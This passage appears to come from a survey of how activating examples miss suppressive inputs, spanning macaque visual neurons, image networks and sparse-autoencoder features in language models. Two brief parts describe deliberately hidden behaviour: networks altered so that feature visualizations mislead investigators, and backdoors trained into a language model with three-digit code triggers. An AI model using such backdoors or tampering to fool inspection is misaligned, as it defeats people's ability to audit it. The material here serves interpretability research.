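The method also works if suppression depends on a combination of the bars. Suppose the neuron is suppressed when both bars are bright or both are dark, so that (x + y)/√2 replaces y in the formula. Each bar then has a variance of 0.75, and their covariance is −0.25. Step 4 gives a variance of 0.5 along (x + y)/√2 and 1 along (x − y)/√2, even if nobody suspected that the combination mattered.

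All of this depends on knowing which stimuli the experimenter showed. Suppose a second neuron fires 20 per cent of the time whatever it is shown, and the computer draws y with a variance of 1/2 from the start. Nothing suppresses this neuron, but the stimuli before its spikes have exactly the same distribution as those in the table, so someone who saw only the stimuli before spikes could not tell the two neurons apart.

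### Suppression in the visual cortex of macaques

In *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005) applied the method to 59 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of anaesthetised macaques. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. Eighteen of the neurons were simple cells, which are sensitive to the exact position of a pattern and to whether it is light or dark, and 41 were complex cells, which are much less sensitive to either. Each neuron's stimulus was a row of 8 to 32 bars, aligned with the orientation the neuron responded to best. Every 10 milliseconds, for 15 to 80 minutes, a computer showed a new frame in which each bar was randomly black or white. The analysis used the 16 frames before each spike.

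Standard models describe a simple cell with one excitatory pattern and a complex cell with two, and neither includes the kind of suppressive pattern this method detects. Rust and colleagues found at least one suppressive pattern in 41 of the 59 cells. One simple cell had four suppressive patterns and three excitatory ones besides its average, and one complex cell had seven of each. In cells that responded best to movement in one direction, the suppressive patterns mostly moved in the opposite direction. Among cells with suppressive patterns, the strongest suppression reduced the response to the strongest excitation by an average of 63 per cent.

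Rust and colleagues then tested suppressive patterns directly in some of the complex cells. They played a movie of a cell's strongest excitatory pattern and added its strongest suppressive pattern. This lowered the response, which a model with only the excitatory patterns had failed to predict. A cue is a suppressor if adding it to an activating input lowers the response, and they had identified these cues from the stimuli that preceded spikes. Activating examples can therefore reveal suppression if they come from a known distribution that includes the suppressive pattern often enough.

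The method needs many examples. Rust and colleagues recorded an average of about 55,000 spikes per cell, or 229 for each dimension of the stimulus. An earlier study of cats used a related method and found no suppressive patterns, probably because it recorded fewer spikes. Schwartz and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, at least 100 spikes per dimension for V1. By that standard, the 40 activating examples that a describing model often receives would be too few for even one dimension.

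### False suppressors and missed ones

Schwartz and colleagues warn that the method is guaranteed to work only if the stimuli follow a multidimensional bell curve. They simulated a neuron with two suppressive directions and showed it stimuli made of black and white elements. The analysis found four suppressive directions, two of them false.

A neuron that responds only to the sum of two bars can look as if their difference suppresses it. Let x and y each be 1 for white or −1 for black, and suppose the neuron fires only when x + y = 2. Both bars must then be white, so x − y is 0 before every spike. Because x − y varies across the full set of stimuli but not before spikes, it looks suppressive. With bell-curve stimuli, x − y would vary just as much at every value of x + y, so it would no longer look suppressive.

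The variance before spikes should be compared with the variance among stimuli that excite the neuron equally strongly, rather than among all stimuli. Rust and colleagues used black and white bars because bell-curve stimuli drove the neurons too weakly. To correct the comparison, they grouped the stimuli by how well they matched the excitatory patterns, then equalised the variance within each group. They also showed six cells both kinds of stimulus as a check and found similar numbers of patterns with each.

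False suppressors can also come from the neuron's own recent activity. After a spike, a neuron briefly cannot fire, no matter what the stimulus is. Because the method is based on the assumption that only recent stimuli affect firing, this pause can show up as a suppressive pattern. Such a pattern usually looks like a delayed copy of an excitatory one, and Rust and colleagues almost never saw such copies.

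The results can also miss real suppressors. Weak ones are lost in the noise, so the number of patterns found is only a lower bound. Others never appear in the stimuli. Rust and colleagues showed each cell bars of only one orientation, and they point out that bars at right angles to these, which were not shown, might have suppressed some cells more strongly.

The method is much better at showing when a neuron fires than at identifying the mechanism, even if the set of patterns is correct. Many different sets would predict exactly the same spikes, and the suppression could come from other cells in V1 or from other parts of the brain.

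### Images that drive a neuron least

Random bars are less useful in later visual areas such as V4, where neurons respond to textures, shapes and colours. Natural images drive these neurons better, but the statistics of such images are far from a bell curve. Researchers have therefore trained artificial networks to predict a neuron's responses to natural images, then used those networks to find images that should drive the neuron least. This method uses more than activating examples, because the training data include the neuron's firing rate for every image, even those that produced few spikes or none.

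In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) built models to predict how 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 respond to images, with each area recorded in two macaques. They kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose responses the models predicted well, and ranked 1.2 million photographs by each neuron's predicted response. They also generated images by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting it to raise or lower the predicted response.

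Many of the neurons fired steadily even while the animal looked at a grey screen, so their activity could fall as well as rise. For these neurons, the images with the lowest predicted responses had something in common, such as a texture or a combination of colours. This is evidence of suppression, because images that merely lacked what excites the neuron could look like almost anything. The researchers confirmed this with a simulated complex cell that had no suppressive input. Its least activating images had no common pattern.

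To check the predictions against recordings, Karantzas and colleagues used images that the animals had seen but that were not in the models' training data, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4. For each neuron, they picked the image with the lowest predicted response. In the steadily firing neurons, the recorded response to this image was usually low and below the neuron's baseline. In neurons that were almost silent for most images, the recorded responses to the chosen images were spread almost evenly from lowest to highest. A nearly silent neuron has little activity to suppress, so we can't tell a suppressive image from an irrelevant one by the neuron's spikes, just as we can't from a ReLU's zeros.

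This check covered only a small set of test images. Karantzas and colleagues used separately trained models to test the extreme images from their larger search, and they acknowledge that their conclusions rely heavily on models.

Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) provide the more direct test in *A Tale of Two Tails*. They trained models of V4 neurons, used them to rank 500,000 natural images by predicted response, and selected the ten highest and ten lowest for each neuron. In a later session they showed the macaque these images along with hundreds of random ones. For a typical neuron, the median response to the highest-ranked images was higher than 98.5 per cent of its responses to random images, while the median response to the lowest-ranked images was higher than only 5.5 per cent. The lowest-ranked images also reduced firing below its level during the grey screen that followed, so they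 did more than fail to excite the neuron.

The macaque saw each of these images separately, so the results show that an image can suppress a neuron's background firing, but not that adding its contents to a preferred image would cancel the response. V1 provides stronger evidence on that point because Rust and colleagues combined the two patterns.

### What preferred images leave out

Gondur and colleagues also tested how much someone can learn about a neuron from its preferred images, those that excite it most. They trained new networks on different selections of images to predict the responses of their V4 models. Training only on preferred images gave worse predictions than training on the same number of random images. With fewer than about 5,000 training images, a mixture of the most and least activating images gave better predictions than random ones.

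People had similar difficulty in another experiment, where they chose which of two images would produce the larger response in a V4 model. Those who had first seen only the model's preferred images did about as well as those who had seen no examples. Seeing both the most and the least activating images improved their choices. Some of this benefit may be unrelated to suppression, since low-response images of any kind help to show where a preference ends. In the experiment with trained networks, low-response images also helped with artificial network units whose activations had been cut off at zero by a ReLU.

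A neuron's preferred images could still reveal what suppresses it if the two were predictably related. In a simple model of V1, for example, the orientation that suppresses a neuron most is at right angles to the one that excites it most. Gondur and colleagues looked for any such relationship among 219 V4 models by checking whether models with similar preferred images also had similar least activating images. The match was little better than when the researchers paired the two kinds of image at random. Knowing what suppresses other neurons with the same preference would therefore help little, though a larger sample might reveal a relationship.

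Karantzas and colleagues found that images that strongly excited one neuron often strongly excited or suppressed others, even in a different monkey. The preferred images of many neurons could therefore serve as candidate suppressors for any one of them, but an experimenter would still have to measure that neuron's responses to find out which images suppress it.

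## Experiments on image networks

Researchers who study artificial image networks can run any image through a network, measure every unit's activation exactly and even change the network's connections. They have tested how much people learn from activating images and searched directly for what suppresses a unit. Most of the networks in these experiments learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

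### What the highest and lowest activations leave open

Feature visualization is a common alternative to collecting activating photographs. A computer starts from noise and adjusts the image to maximize a unit's activation. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved that such an image guarantees little, even if the investigator knows exactly which inputs produce the highest and lowest activations and what those activations are.

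Two simple units show why the images that activate a unit most and least are not enough to determine how it responds to other images. Let x and y be the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. One unit computes 0.9x + 0.1y and the other computes 0.1x + 0.9y. Both have their highest activation, 1, when both pixels are white, and their lowest, 0, when both are black. But when the first pixel is white and the second is black, their activations are 0.9 and 0.1.

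For any other input, an investigator can guess the value halfway between the highest and lowest activations, which is wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even for functions that never fall when an input rises. They also proved that no method can guarantee a correct answer about whether the activation is closer to the highest or the lowest. The extremes fully determine only two of the kinds of function they examined, constants and straight lines in a single variable. The results extend to lists of top-activating photographs. As with Gold's theorem, the investigator can get a guarantee only by narrowing down the possible functions first.

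Geirhos and colleagues also altered networks to make their visualizations misleading. In one network, they added units that detect whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image and suppress one of two signals depending on which it is. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed something unrelated. The altered network classified 68.7 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, down from 69.1 per cent.

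Visualizations can be unrepresentative even if nobody has tampered with the network. In the first two-thirds of an ordinary network's layers, photographs of a class and the visualization of that class produced activations about as different as photographs of different classes did.

### What people learn from activating images

The proofs concern the worst case, and real units may be easier to predict. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested how well people can predict them. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. One square left the activation as high as possible and the other left it as low as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

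Participants who saw nine synthetic visualizations of the unit were right 67 per cent of the time, as were those who saw nine strongly activating photographs. Participants who saw no examples scored 60 per cent, and guessing would give 50. Two of the researchers took the test and scored 69 per cent with visualizations, 73 per cent with photographs and 62 per cent with neither. Always choosing the copy that showed more of the main object gave 63 per cent.

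The examples therefore helped only a little, even though the task was about what strongly activating photographs contain. Finding a cue that silences the unit is harder, because that cue never appears in such photographs.

Later, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) also showed people the images that activated a unit least, then asked them which of two new images activated it more. Accuracy was 83 per cent for the network ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the most activating images with images ranked in the middle by activation, which give almost no information about what activates the unit. People still scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

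Colin and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the test, because people can succeed by ruling out the wrong answer without knowing what the unit detects. It also means the least activating images contain some usable information of their own. As in the similar test with V4 models, that information is not necessarily about suppression.

### Searching for what lowers the total

Researchers had already tried to explain a network's answer by what is missing from the input. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest addition that would change a classifier's answer. For one handwritten 3, the addition was a short line at the top that would have turned the digit into a 5. This works well for digits on a black background, where a black pixel means no ink. But Hesse and colleagues point out that black pixels in a photograph may be part of an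 object, so no colour can stand for absence.

Hesse and colleagues adapted two standard methods to look for suppressors. The first, attribution, calculates how much each part of an input raises or lowers a unit's activation. Researchers usually calculate attribution for a class on images of that class, which seldom contain cues that count against it. Non-target attribution keeps the same class but uses images of other classes, where such cues are more likely to appear. The second, minimisation, searches for the images or patches that give a unit its lowest total before the ReLU.

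The researchers first tried both methods on a small network that they had built by hand to detect motion, modelled on a circuit in the fly's visual system. The network receives two consecutive video frames. One of its outputs is the amount of left-to-right motion minus the amount of right-to-left motion. The patches that activate this output most contain only left-to-right motion, and standard attribution also highlights only that motion. Someone using these methods would correctly conclude that left-to-right motion activates the output but would miss that right-to-left motion suppresses it.

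Both adapted methods identified right-to-left motion as the suppressor. Non-target attribution gave it a negative score in a video with motion in both directions, and the least activating patch contained that motion. A second output averages the two directions, so it has no suppressor. The total for its least activating patch was exactly zero, which correctly indicated this.

In the next test, the network learned its own weights. Hesse and colleagues trained it to tell whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The most activating patches for the "no green pixel" output showed only the other colours. Minimisation revealed the green pixel. The weights confirmed that green suppressed the output, which had a positive connection from a channel that responded to red and blue and a negative one from a channel that responded to green. When the researchers added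 a green pixel to images without one, the output fell from an average of 0.22 to −0.11.

Minimisation also showed that red pixels suppressed the "green pixel" output, which was unexpected because red pixels were equally common in both classes. The weights confirmed this suppression too.

### Inserting patches into photographs

An ImageNet network's weights are harder to check, and the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues mean that knowing a unit's minimum and maximum guarantees little about how it responds in between. Hesse and colleagues therefore tested their candidate suppressors by intervention. For each unit in a network's final layer, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. This closely follows the definition of a suppressor because it adds a cue to inputs that already activate the unit.

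The experiments used three networks. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares and processes each as a token. The table gives the average total across all units and photographs.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
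|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Random patches show how much of the drop comes from covering a corner and creating unnatural edges. They lowered the average by 10 per cent in VGG19 and 11 per cent in ResNet-50, while the least activating patches lowered it by 68 and 83 per cent. The least activating patches also had the larger effect in the transformer, but its numbers are not comparable with these because the researchers recorded the lowest total of any token for each photograph.

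Patches based on the earlier NOT formulas, which record only that a concept and a neuron's active regions don't overlap, had almost no effect. For the VGG19 units with such a formula, these patches gave an average of 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches.

The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random patches in all 512 of VGG19's final units, 2,036 of ResNet-50's 2,048 and 615 of the transformer's 768. In ResNet-50, the effect was weaker in the middle layers than in the first and last.

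Hesse and colleagues also looked at which images suppressed some of ResNet-50's units. For units that helped identify one class, the least activating patches often came from similar classes. For example, parts of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, suppressed one unit that supported "Border Collie". If this pattern is general, an investigator could look for suppressors among things similar to whatever activates a unit. But for each unit they illustrated, the researchers hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches, and the full sets were more mixed.

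### A skin-lesion classifier that relied on absence

A network's reliance on a missing cue can matter in practice. In one well-known collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to rely on the patch instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues created an extreme version of this problem by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one.

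An existing remedy penalises the network during training if the patch contributes to the "benign" output. Hesse and colleagues compared this with a version that also penalises any effect of the patch on the "malignant" output. The table shows accuracy on three versions of the test set, in which half the images are benign and half malignant.

| Penalty during training | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
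|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| On the "benign" output | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| On both outputs | 89% | 81% | 59% |

With no penalty, the network classified almost every image without a patch as malignant. The standard penalty seemed to fix most of this, raising accuracy on images without patches from 51 to 77 per cent. But the network still treated the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. It correctly identified 88 per cent of malignant images without a patch, but only 17 per cent of those with one.

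Penalising both effects raised accuracy on images without patches to 81 per cent, the same as a network trained without patches. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that they had largely removed the bias. But the penalised network identified only 43 per cent of malignant images with a patch, so the patch still suppressed the "malignant" output.

No malignant training image contained a patch, so the cue never appeared with the trigger. The training images that activate the "malignant" output would look like ordinary malignant lesions. The researchers found the remaining problem by putting patches where they had never appeared. They knew to try this because they had created the bias themselves.

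### Whether the lowest total matters

Hamblin and colleagues argued in 2024 that the most inhibiting images may reveal little about what a feature does. The ReLU turns every negative total into zero, so totals of −1 and −100 have the same effect on the rest of the network. Training therefore doesn't directly favor especially low totals, and the image with the lowest one may not be important to the network.

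They also argued that people often cannot make sense of these images. In the first layer of the network they studied, the most inhibiting images looked like the most exciting ones with the colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. A first-layer total is a weighted sum of pixel values, so reversing the contrast reverses the effect. In later layers, they saw no obvious relationship between the two sets of images.

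One experiment tested 48 people on 15 features from each of an early, a middle and a late layer. For each feature, participants saw six of the images that excited it most, then tried to pick the most exciting and the most inhibiting of nine new images. They were good at finding the exciting image in all three layers, but significantly better at finding the inhibiting one in the early layer than in the middle and late layers.

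This is the most direct test of whether people can infer what suppresses a feature from activating images alone, and beyond the first layer they mostly could not. The result fits recordings from V4, where neurons with similar most activating images did not have similar least activating images. The inhibiting images may still be important, because an image can suppress a feature for reasons nobody could guess from what excites it.

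The objection about the ReLU is more serious for the patch experiment because the totals in the table were measured before the ReLU. With 64-pixel patches, the average in VGG19 fell to −0.38. In the convolutional networks, each total is also an average over many positions in the image. Suppose a unit has totals of 8, 4, 0 and 0 at four positions, for an average of 3. If a patch changes the last total to −8, the average falls to 1. After the ReLU, the activations are 8, 4, 0 and 0 with or without the patch, so the patch doesn't affect the rest of the network. Some of the measured drop could come from changes like this.

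Another experiment by Hesse and colleagues avoids this problem by measuring the effect on ResNet-50's final answer. For photographs that the network classified correctly, they found the unit that contributed most to each answer. When they pasted that unit's eight least activating patches along the borders, the answer changed in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But a patch showing part of another dog can also change the answer by providing evidence for that dog. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising above its original value, the figures fell to 8.2 and 3.5 per cent.

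Suppression therefore affects the network's answers, but much less than the first comparison suggests. The restricted figure may still be too low, because the patches came from only one unit per photograph.

### Images that excite and inhibit at once

Hamblin and colleagues recommend looking instead for maximally tense images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at the same time. The negative weights clearly matter for these images, because without the inhibition the feature would wrongly activate on them.

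To find tense images, the researchers estimate how much each unit in an earlier layer contributes to the feature's total. They multiply the unit's activation by the rate at which the total changes with it, then add up the positive and negative results separately. An image is tense if both sums are large. The method depends on the two sums adding up to roughly the feature's total. They found that this holds well between most layers of several networks, but not for raw pixels, and that it holds less well in networks that use batch normalization, a common rescaling step.

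The drug-dose unit shows how the two approaches differ. Minimisation selects the text that mentions a prescription but asks for no dose. This correctly points to prescriptions, but mentioning one does not change the activation in that text. The tense text is the dose request that mentions a prescription, where the mention does change the activation.

Now suppose chess moves also subtracted 6 from the total, compared with 4 for a prescription. Minimisation would select texts with chess moves first, although in ordinary text they never appear in a dose request and so never silence the unit. A search of ordinary text for tense examples would still find the prescriptions, but it would miss the chess moves, which an investigator interested in unusual inputs would need to know about.

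### Interference that looks like suppression

Tense images have a problem of their own. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 for a curve, 1 for a dog and 2 for both, while another has an activation of 1 for a dog only. A curve feature can subtract the second neuron from the first:

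| Image | First neuron | Second neuron | Curve feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Curve and dog | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The dog both excites and inhibits the curve feature, but the inhibition only cancels interference from the shared neuron. Adding a dog to a curve leaves the feature unchanged, so the dog does not meet the definition of a suppressor.

Hamblin and colleagues produced this effect in small networks trained to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 neurons in the middle layer, each number affected only its own output. With fewer neurons, a number could also excite and inhibit the other numbers' outputs. In another small network, each output was active when exactly one of two inputs was on. Some inhibition was necessary here to keep the output silent when both inputs were on. But when the researchers made the network share neurons, irrelevant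 excitation and inhibition also appeared.

Large networks probably have the same problem. In the deeper layers of an ImageNet network, the same images often scored as tense for many different features. Some ranked in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 features tested. These images typically showed one simple thing, such as a dog's face or an emergency vehicle. Shared neurons would explain this, though the researchers could not rule out other causes.

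The patch experiments give better evidence than tense images do that a cue suppresses a unit, because they change the input and measure the result, although the measurement should come after the ReLU. Tense images are better for finding suppression that matters on ordinary inputs. An investigator could use tense images to choose cues, then add each cue to activating images and discard any, like the dog, that leave the activation unchanged. Another option is to disable connections, as Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) did in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* to test their theory that inhibition makes features more selective.

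All of these methods use information that a list of activating examples leaves out, such as the totals before the ReLU, the network's response to other images or its internal connections.

### Suppressors that appear in activating images

A suppressor can appear in an activating image if it suppresses the feature in only part of the image. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the most important features was active around the animal but not on it. When the researchers masked the animal, the feature became inactive in the surroundings too. For rabbits, the feature seems to represent something like "there is a rabbit in this image, but not here".

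Someone who looked only at the active parts of these images would see background and call the feature a background detector. A map of the whole image would show a gap where the rabbit is, but an ordinary background detector would leave the same gap. Masking the rabbit distinguishes this feature from an ordinary background detector, which would still respond to the rest of the scene.

A feature's activity in one patch of an image can depend on other patches, because transformers mix information from across the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the most active patches often merely accompany what causes a feature to activate. One feature seemed to detect open mouths but activated only when eyes and a nose were also present, as in a roaring face. Inserting patches chosen for their estimated causal influence restored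 or suppressed features more effectively than inserting the most active patches.

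## Tests of language-model features on text that should activate them

An investigator can test the description of a language-model feature by writing text that fits the description and checking whether the feature is active on it. Like every other check, this reveals some wrong descriptions and misses others. In the 1980s, two psychologists studying how people test their guesses about a simple rule worked out which checks reveal which mistakes.

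### Which checks catch which mistakes

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fitted. Many people guessed something like "even numbers that go up by two" and proposed triples such as 8, 10, 12. These all fitted, but the rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

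Klayman and Ha (1987) explained in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* why the mistake was so hard to notice. People had proposed triples that fit their guess, which Klayman and Ha called a positive test strategy. Their guess was narrower than the rule, so every triple that matched the guess also matched the rule. The same strategy works well when a guess is too broad. If the rule had been "even numbers that go up by two" and the guess "three numbers in increasing order", proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake.

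A feature's description can also be too narrow or too broad. For the drug-dose feature, "requests for a dose of ibuprofen that mention no prescription" is too narrow, and "requests for a drug dose" is too broad.

| Check | Can it catch a description that is too narrow? | Can it catch one that is too broad? |
|---|---|---|
| Does text that activates the feature fit the description? | Yes | No |
| Does text that doesn't fit the description activate the feature? | Yes | No |
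| Does text that fits the description activate the feature? | No | Yes |
| Does text that leaves the feature inactive fit the description? | No | Yes |

Both checks that can catch an overbroad description need information about inactive text, but checking passages that fit the description usually takes far fewer passages than checking random inactive ones. Suppose again that a million passages include 5,000 dose requests, of which 500 mention a prescription. Someone who picks inactive passages at random will find one of these 500 about once in 2,000 tries, compared with about once in ten for someone who picks passages that fit the description. Klayman and Ha likewise argued that testing predicted cases is often a sensible strategy when the property in question is rare.

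### Counterexamples that change the description

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, and some of the descriptions were too broad. One neuron was active on the phrase "not all", but GPT-4 first described it as a neuron for "all". To correct mistakes like this, the researchers asked GPT-4 to propose possible counterexamples, measured the neuron's activation on them, and had GPT-4 revise its description using the results. Revision raised the descriptions' scores. The researchers thus used counterexamples to write the description as well as to test it.

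The description "all" left out a requirement. The neuron probably activates only when "not" is also present. If so, nothing has to suppress it when "all" appears alone. An overbroad description therefore doesn't prove that a suppressor exists.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a more extreme example from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features. The catalogue described one feature as covering web development instructions, but text written from that description did not activate the feature at all. Text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Neuronpedia's description of another feature mentioned third-person singular verbs, but the trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. Both descriptions fit some activating text, but they also fit much text that lacks the trigger.

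An investigator can edit a text that activates a feature to find out whether the feature's description lacks a requirement or an exception. Suppose a text about Dart still activates a feature after someone adds a paragraph about another web programming language. The other language then doesn't suppress the feature, at least in that text, and general web development text leaves the feature inactive because it lacks Dart. But adding a prescription to a dose request makes the drug-dose feature inactive, so that feature's description needs an exception.

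In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that the neurons were active on only 64 per cent of the sentences that matched their descriptions. This test did not separate the two kinds of mistake. The researchers also intervened on the neurons to test whether they carried the described concepts' influence through the model, and found little or no such influence. A neuron can therefore be active on roughly the right text without being the part of the model that matters for the concept.

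Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, later looked for counterexamples that closely resemble the activating text. They report that these expose false descriptions more effectively, and present them mainly as a better way to evaluate descriptions. They also improved the descriptions by refining them over several rounds and splitting each one into components, since a single feature may respond to several unrelated things.

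Counterexamples can also show that a feature represents something much simpler than its description. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. They inserted tokens associated with a feature into other text to see whether those tokens were enough to activate it, and had a language model search for counterexamples. A closely related conference paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, reports that variants of the reasoning texts that most strongly activate a feature can suppress it. It concludes that sparse autoencoder features can track simple patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning.

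A variant of this kind is a near-miss negative, but it doesn't necessarily contain a suppressor. If a rewrite replaces "therefore" with "so" and the feature becomes inactive, the feature may have needed "therefore". To check, the investigator would have to put "therefore" back and keep the other changes. If the feature became active again, those changes would not be enough to suppress it.

### How scores change with harder negatives

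Most scoring still uses random inactive text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) follows the common practice of writing descriptions from a feature's ten most strongly activating sentences, and it scores them on ten random sentences that leave the feature inactive. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) obtained descriptions of each feature from three language models and treated agreement among the models as a sign of reliability, but they also scored the descriptions on random inactive text. Agreement does little to show that a description omits an exception, because three models shown only dose requests will probably all write "requests for a drug dose". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the describing models may share biases.

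In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan measured how much the choice of inactive passages affects the scores of feature descriptions. They had two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, describe SAE features from activating examples. Each model then scored the other's descriptions by using them to predict whether the feature would be active on a given passage. The researchers tested each description once against random inactive passages and once against inactive passages on which a similar feature was active.

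Their score is the probability that the scoring model ranks a random activating passage above a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The table averages their results for 100 randomly chosen features from ordinary SAEs in each of eight language models.

| Describing model | Scoring model | Random negatives | Harder negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
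| Qwen | Mistral | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.76 | 0.68 |

With harder negatives, the score fell in all 16 combinations of language model and describing model. The largest drop was from 0.83 to 0.68, for Gemma-2-9B with Qwen describing. Qwen's small average lead as a describer also disappeared, so results on random text may poorly predict which describing method draws fine distinctions better.

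These drops don't show how many descriptions lack an exception. Suppose the scoring model applies "requests for a drug dose" perfectly. If the random negatives include no dose requests, the description scores 1. If 10 of the 50 harder negatives are dose requests that mention a prescription, the scoring model wrongly labels those 10 as activating, and the score falls only to 0.9. A larger drop could come from a more serious mistake in the description, or from a scoring model that is poor at fine distinctions.

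Delisle and Tan used the harder negatives only for scoring and did not show them to the describing models. Unlike GPT-4 in OpenAI's revision procedure, those models therefore had no chance to add the missing exception. Showing a describing model ten dose requests that activate the feature and ten that don't would give it a chance to notice the prescriptions. The investigator would then need new near-miss negatives to score the revised description, because success on the ten the model had already seen would prove little.

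Testing only on random negatives can hide false alarms, even when no description is involved. In a separate experiment, reported in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into a language model, meaning hidden responses to a particular trigger. For 16 of these, the trigger was a three-digit code. The backdoors responded to the correct code 95.3 per cent of the time and to other codes only 0.1 per cent of the time. They responded to near-miss codes 4.5 per cent of the time, even though the training text included near-miss triggers to train the model not to respond to them.

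De Schamphelaere and colleagues also found that trying to avoid overly broad descriptions can produce ones that are too narrow. They trained a language model to write text that activates a given feature as strongly as possible. When a describing model was given this text as examples, its descriptions matched only 38 per cent of new activating passages, compared with 71 per cent for descriptions based on ordinary text, but they also wrongly matched fewer passages that did not activate the feature. The researchers attribute the narrow descriptions to a lack of variety in the generated text, although choosing more varied examples did not close the gap.

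A narrow description may happen to exclude a suppressed case without identifying what suppresses the feature. For example, "questions about the dose of ibuprofen for adults" excludes most prescription drugs, so it will make few mistakes about prescriptions, but readers won't learn from it that mentioning a prescription silences the feature. Text that a model writes to maximise activation is especially unlikely to reveal this, because training steers the model away from anything that lowers the activation.

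### New text that resembles the activating examples

A feature may be inactive on text that matches its description because the description is poor, or because the feature fails to activate on text very similar to its activating examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures the second kind of failure without using descriptions. It defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that the feature activates on text similar to its activating examples, and estimates this probability in four steps.

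1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 activating examples. Ten are the strongest, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations. Each example is the activating token with ten tokens on either side.
2. Show the examples to GPT-4.1-mini and ask it to write ten new texts like them.
3. Run the new texts through the model and its SAE.
4. Calculate the share of new texts that activate the feature.

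In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this happened because some descriptions were too general.

They first studied an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. From a sample of 10,000 features, they kept only those with at least 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens. They also required that at least 90 per cent of a feature's shortened examples still activate it, since otherwise a feature might fail on the new texts just because they were short. These filters left 2,061 features.

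Most of these features had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 (6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and for 23 features it was 0.2 or less. Someone who read only the activating examples and the interpretability score would have no reason to suspect that these features had low sensitivity.

With only ten texts per feature, some low scores will be due to chance. If every feature activated on 87 per cent of similar texts, which is close to the average for SAEs of this size, and the ten texts were independent, only about seven of the 1,347 features would score 0.5 or less, and almost certainly none would score 0.2 or less. The texts are not fully independent, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote all ten in one response, so chance could account for somewhat more low scores. It is still unlikely to explain most of the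 82.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4.1-mini misunderstood the examples. To test this, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with activating examples of highly interpretable features, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, the raters judged 79 per cent indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that did activate it. They judged only one of the 62 unrelated. They also rated every text written for a different feature as unrelated or only weakly related, so they weren't accepting every text as a match.

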